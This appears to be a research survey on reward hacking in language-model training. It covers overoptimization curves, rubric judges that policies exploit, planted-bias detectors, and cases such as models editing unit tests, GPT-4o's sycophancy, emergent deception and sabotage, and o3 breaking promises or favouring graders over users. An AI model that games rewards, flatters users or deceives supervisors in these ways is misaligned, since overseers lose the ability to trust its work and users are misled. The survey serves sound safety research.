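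The reward is sparse again, since a nearly complete proof fails. Breaking a theorem into smaller statements can help because each one can pass or fail on its own, but someone has to choose useful ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem that maps the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another.

The kernel also does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy or false statement. A policy that writes its own statements could earn rewards by proving something trivial. It is safest for people to finalize the statements before training starts.

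OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why the exact statement being proved matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI released a Lean version of the argument, which took GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours to write and verify. The official prize problem has four alternative statements, A to D, and OpenAI proved C and D, which say that a smooth solution can break down. C and D allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B do not. Lean can confirm that the proof of C is correct, but people have to read C to know that it allows this force.

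Formal checking solves the problem of a grader who cannot follow the argument, but people still have to decide whether the result was worth proving. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) notes that, for another set of OpenAI proofs, a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

### When similar judges train and test a model

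Testing a policy with the judge used to train it, or with a similar judge, cannot distinguish better work from work that fits the judge's biases. Suppose the judge adds five points for a confident tone, and training makes a policy sound more confident without improving its content. The policy gains five points on any test that judge marks, and can outscore a policy with better content that was trained another way. The scores are therefore unreliable both for measuring how much a policy improved and for comparing rewards.

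The studies differ considerably in how well they avoid this.

| Study | Source of the training reward | Grader of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with doctors' criteria; answer key for GPQA-Diamond |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, long answers | Probability of the reference answer | Perplexity of the reference answer |
| Wu and colleagues, biographies | FactScore, a checker based on Wikipedia | FactScore |
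| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Exact program |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Its own verifier | Its own verifier on in-house problems; experts on contest problems |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Frozen Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2 and other models; human readers |

Gunjal and colleagues' 31% gain is the hardest to interpret. Doctors' criteria make the test partly independent, but GPT-4o-mini decides whether an answer meets them, and it also judged the training. A test based on written criteria also favours a policy trained on written criteria. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because that test has an answer key. Similarly, *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and the model also improved on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA. Exact tests like these can show that training on rubrics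 produced a real improvement, but not that the model's open-ended answers improved.

Using another company's model as the test judge helps only if it makes different errors. Models trained on similar text and human preferences may all give higher scores to confident or detailed answers, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Human graders are the best check for fiction, where readers' preferences are close to being the standard. Motwani and colleagues' human result of 70.5% is near GPT-5.2's 73.9%, which suggests the model judge was not badly wrong. For factual or technical work, people's preferences are less reliable. ARGO's first reward model learned from people's choices to put concrete deliverables above accuracy, and similar people could make the same choices when grading the finished policy. DeepSeek avoided this by having mathematicians look for errors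 in the proofs instead of asking which proof they preferred.

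## Experiments that measure reward hacking against a stronger judge

To tell reward hacking from real progress, researchers train a policy on scores from a weak or deliberately flawed judge. At intervals, they also grade the same outputs with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, but if the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

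### How true reward rises and then falls

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people. They instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score for the policy's answers, which they called the gold reward.

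They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

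The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that are rare under $\pi_0$. For best-of-n it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

The gain in gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation helps and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning,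 the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more gradually, falling to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using values of $n$ up to 1,000, still held when they ran the experiment up to 60,000.

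Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual defence against drifting too far, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

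If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, but the true score would still rise in a straight line. If the noise varied as much as the true score, for example, each extra proxy point would add half a true point, however far the optimisation went. Because the true score turned down, the small reward models must have made errors of another kind, such as patterned errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

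### What later work adds to the curves

The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

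Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers. If a share $p$ of them suit a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ answers. When true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is at most

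$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, the data can support a gain of at most $4.2\sigma$, and a divergence above about 8.7 does not raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data raises it to only $4.7\sigma$. Collecting more preferences therefore permits more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Curves of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The rule describes the best gain that the data can support, so its curve levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall. It doesn't predict how much worse a policy gets with too much optimization.

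### Judges that credit criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies exploit rubrics, which were meant to give judges less room for error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted list of criteria. In each field, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judge was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

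Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
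| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies showed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

These rates overstate the damage. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few of its new credits reflect real improvement, so the share of mistaken ones rises even if its answers get no worse. The panel's own scores measure the damage better. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. By these measures, the later steps of training on the weak judge undid some of the earlier progress but left the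 policy well above its starting point.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, using GPT-5.4 to explain each error and a smaller model to classify the explanations:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the required reason.
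- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Training the policy seems to have led to more errors of the same types rather than to new types.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

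A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

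| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, perhaps because it is harder to list every way an answer could go wrong than to list what it should contain. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

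The comparison also has a weakness, because the instructions for judging without a rubric favored concise answers. Judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring their share. As answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect length. Even so, a patient who reads the longer answer sees more false statements. The loss of relevance is also harder to explain by length.

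Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But when the panel had no rubric, even the science policy trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

### Planting a bias and looking for it

In these experiments nobody knows in advance which mistakes the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they choose the mistake. One judge scores the answer against its rubric, and a second looks for a planted feature. The policy's reward is

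$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. Six of the eight runs led to hacking within the training period.

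They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most frequent result and the range.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began, step | Range | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
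| HealthBench, warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it was more common in good ones. Policies were late to discover self-praise, the feature most concentrated in bad answers. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger found mostly in good attempts spreads as training reinforces correct work. Once hacking began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked for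 it, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The exploits could make the model perform worse. Training with the clean judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The detector is a language-model agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the exploit is, and then searches the steps between for the point where the exploit starts to spread. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates of that point were off by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six cases when running on Claude Opus, but its average error was 46 steps.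 A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points missed three of the six. The specialised detector cost about 5 cents a run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

The detector was better at identifying when hacking began than what caused it. In one run, the policy had learned to end with phrases such as "feel free". The detector cited that phrase as evidence but labelled the problem as length inflation. Wang and colleagues evaluated it only on the six runs where hacking had occurred, so the results give no false-alarm rate. A developer would need that rate before letting a detector halt an expensive training run. The planted features leave obvious traces in the text, whereas a subtly misleading argument may not.

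### Remedies and what they cost

A better training judge has the largest measured effect in these experiments, but it has to grade every attempt. Much of the work on remedies therefore tries to get better results from a judge that takes little compute to run.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a new random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Within a step, the method scores all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Changing the criteria between steps is meant to stop a stock phrase or layout that satisfies one generic criterion from earning a reward every time. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

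The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table gives average reference scores from steps 400 to 600, late in training.

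| Model size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Most of these figures come from single runs, and small differences between them may be noise. A second 4B medical run with 50% dropout averaged 23.1 instead of 26.2, which would erase the gain. The 8B model's 7-point improvement in science is more convincing because it is more than twice that 3.1-point difference.

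Dropout mainly slows the decline. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Stopping either run at its peak would have given a higher score than continuing with dropout. This fits the mathematics, because before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping criteria at random changes only the overall size of the average incentive. An exploit is still rewarded on average, but less consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

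Duplicate criteria weaken ordinary dropout. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raises the chance of dropping both to 50%. It improved late reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from one of two pairs of runs in the 4B medical setting, and in the other pair ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

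Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop at the peak that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it located the panel's peak to within 100 steps. But it cannot reveal what the rubric omits, because the answers it uses are written to satisfy that rubric.

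Another approach is to replace the judge with a program wherever possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy it. A judge grades the remaining criteria without the image, so it cannot work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. If a response fails an essential criterion, its whole reward is zero.

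To test the grading, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad responses and measured how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
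| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is almost the same in every row, so a standard test of the judge would not have shown the difference. Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18% of adversarial cases.

Across three training sets, the method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than rewarding the final answer alone did. Yu and colleagues did not track these runs with a reference judge, so the gains could come from richer feedback as well as from less hacking. They also picked the best checkpoint of each run using the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The method also requires several frontier models to write the rubrics and about 18,000 labelled examples to train the grader.

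### When the reference judge is fooled too

Errors that both judges share make hacking look smaller than it is. If a policy picks up a habit that earns 20 undeserved points from the training judge and 15 from the reference judge, both curves rise and the gap between them shows only 5 points of hacking. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Such a divergence is therefore good evidence of a problem, unless the reference judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. Curves that rise together are much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

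In CHERRL, a policy trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the policy trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the exploits happen to match that judge's preferences.

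Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. On a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By the experts' standard, the panel was no better than that judge, and some of the credits it rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence that policies exploited it is stronger. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 models, not by policies trained to satisfy a judge, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the panel resists such training.

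Reward hacking remains a problem when people serve as the reference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. The rubric experiments of 2026 found a similar effect with AI judges. Policies trained on a weak judge got it to credit more and more claims that a stronger panel rejected. No human evaluator graded these policies' answers, so the experiments do not test whether the effect extends to people.

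Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which was a correct answer for questions and passing every unit test for programs. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model learned to answer correctly but not to explain its answers, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. If these evaluators had been the reference judge, they would have missed much of the improvement from the outcome reward.

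## What has been seen in large training runs and deployed models

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the reward and kept a second measure to check it against. A commercial model learns from many rewards, some measured and some judged, and outsiders see only the finished model. Developers and evaluators have observed models gaming both kinds of reward at full scale, but have rarely identified which reward was responsible.

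### Cheating on tests, and what else the model learned

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on programming tasks. The tasks came from environments that Anthropic used to train its own models, and they had flaws that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem.

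The model had help finding these flaws. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate the reward, then trained it in real programming environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes two ways of giving the hints. One was to explain the exploits in the prompt. The other was to fine-tune the model on invented articles and papers about the exploits, so that it knew about them without being told in the prompt. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model cheats, but not how often a model would start cheating without help.

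After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to the training tasks, including through deception and sabotage. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour in areas where training never rewarded it. In Anthropic's experiments, it appeared after reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on the documents did not cause it. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to treating itself as a bad model.

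One remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on tests, but the cheating spreads less into other misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that strict prompts against cheating had the opposite effect. A plausible reason is that a model told not to cheat but rewarded for cheating earns its reward by disobeying, so training reinforces disobedience too. Permitting the cheating removes that conflict. Anthropic also had success with more conventional measures, namely preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied.

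Anthropic's models and environments are not public, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described three exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When information about the exploits came only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

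Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, Olmo-7B misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. A copy trained with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating is less certain. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the average misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. Training on documents about cheating may therefore cause some of the damage that experiments of this kind attribute to rewarding it.

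The evidence for inoculation prompting was weaker too. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo-7B, including requests to cheat and prohibitions on cheating. The model learned to cheat with all six, and the effects on other behaviour were less clear than in Anthropic's study. The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader after finding that Anthropic's graders misclassified confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned.

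### Why some models hardly learn to cheat

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the opposite difficulty. The non-profit research group wanted models that cheat so that it could test ways of detecting them. It assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with a flawed verifier it would fool. A secure verifier checked the same programs, and any that passed only the flawed check were suspected hacks.

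EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of the training. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts at the task that had bugs the flawed verifier's tests missed.

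Differences in exploration may explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the policy has tried it, so sparse rewards hinder learning to cheat just as they hinder learning to succeed honestly. Anthropic's hints made early attempts much more likely. EleutherAI also included clues, but disguised them as specifications, logs or error messages. When Golechha and colleagues relied on documents alone, they had to enlarge the groups and loosen the clipping limit before any model learned to cheat.

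The difficulty of the honest task also affects whether a model learns to cheat. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight cheats and passes. If the other seven fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +2.65. If four of the seven pass honestly, the cheat and each honest success get only +0.77. Golechha and colleagues found more consistent cheating after switching to problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. They also used just three exploits, which a model could memorise and reuse on every problem. Each of EleutherAI's 26 exploits worked against a particular verifier, so a success on one problem was less useful on the next.

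Models also differ in how readily they carry over cheating to new exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits, then tested them on 13 others. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked to, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Yet GPT-OSS was the family that did not learn to cheat in Golechha and colleagues' documents-only runs. Whether a model starts cheating seems to depend on the combination of model and training, and no family is reliably safe.

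The absence of cheating in a small training run is weak evidence that a large one will be free of it. The *DeepSeek-R1* run described earlier included more than five million scored attempts, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would be expected to turn up about five times.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

A reward based on users' approval was involved in one of the best-known failures in a deployed model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

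OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Users rate only answers they have already received, so using their ratings to score new attempts would normally require a model that predicts those ratings.

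A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can change which answer scores higher overall. For example, a flattering answer might score 0.5 points lower than a balanced one on the primary signal but 1 point higher on predicted user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and ratings have a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. If ratings have a weight of 0.6 instead, it scores 0.1 higher, and training begins to favour flattery.

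The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and does not report training a copy without the ratings signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

OpenAI also missed the problem in its checks before release. The model did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just begun using as a reward in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased people without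 helping them.

### A habit that OpenAI traced to its reward

OpenAI has identified the responsible reward in one less serious case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and it rose further with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its staff found the cause. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

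The staff then used the training records to compare attempts at the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the attempts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

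OpenAI thinks reused training data helped spread the habit of mentioning goblins. Reinforcement learning produced answers that mentioned them, some of those answers were reused in supervised fine-tuning, and later models learned to imitate them. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Because it made both changes, the result doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused examples.

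This investigation was unusually easy because mentions of goblins are simple to count, while excessive agreement is harder to measure. OpenAI's staff could also compare how individual rewards scored different attempts at the same task, which outsiders cannot do.

### Does the model pursue the grader's judgement?

Cheating, flattery and goblins are specific habits that rewards encouraged. A model could also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

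Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that cares about the user and one that cares about its score can behave identically. Asking a model to choose between the user and its score does not reliably show which it cares about. In one test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and fine-tuned each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as articles and memos. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the second, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no reminder of the documents, and calculated

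$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, such as a list comprehension. $G_f$ means the grader favours the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other party favours its opposite. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model follows the users instead, the gap is negative.

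The second party is needed because a model may assume that everyone shares the grader's taste. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an EU law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and started using them. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out this assumption as an explanation for the model's behaviour.

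To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's preference for the grader and partly to weak training of that version. The method seems better suited to comparing stages of one model's training than to establishing whom a single model aims to please.

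They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The average preference for the grader over users, the leadership or an invented EU law rose over the course of training, while preferences among the other three changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

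In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
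|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any of these documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep the promise in most cases. The model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

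Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward hacking increases reward-seeking, using two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests as the outcome reward, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. The average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that GPT-OSS-120B developed a stronger tendency to cheat. The documents were not about editing tests, so the increase in the gap suggests that the models had learned something more general than one exploit.

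These before-and-after comparisons are stronger evidence about cause than the o3 trend, which comes from a single run. They show that training on an exploitable outcome reward can increase reward-seeking. But neither experiment included a copy trained on a learned reward model, so the comparisons do not show which kind of reward increases it more. Most of the tasks were also short programs, and the method may work less well on long ones, where models recalled the documents less reliably.

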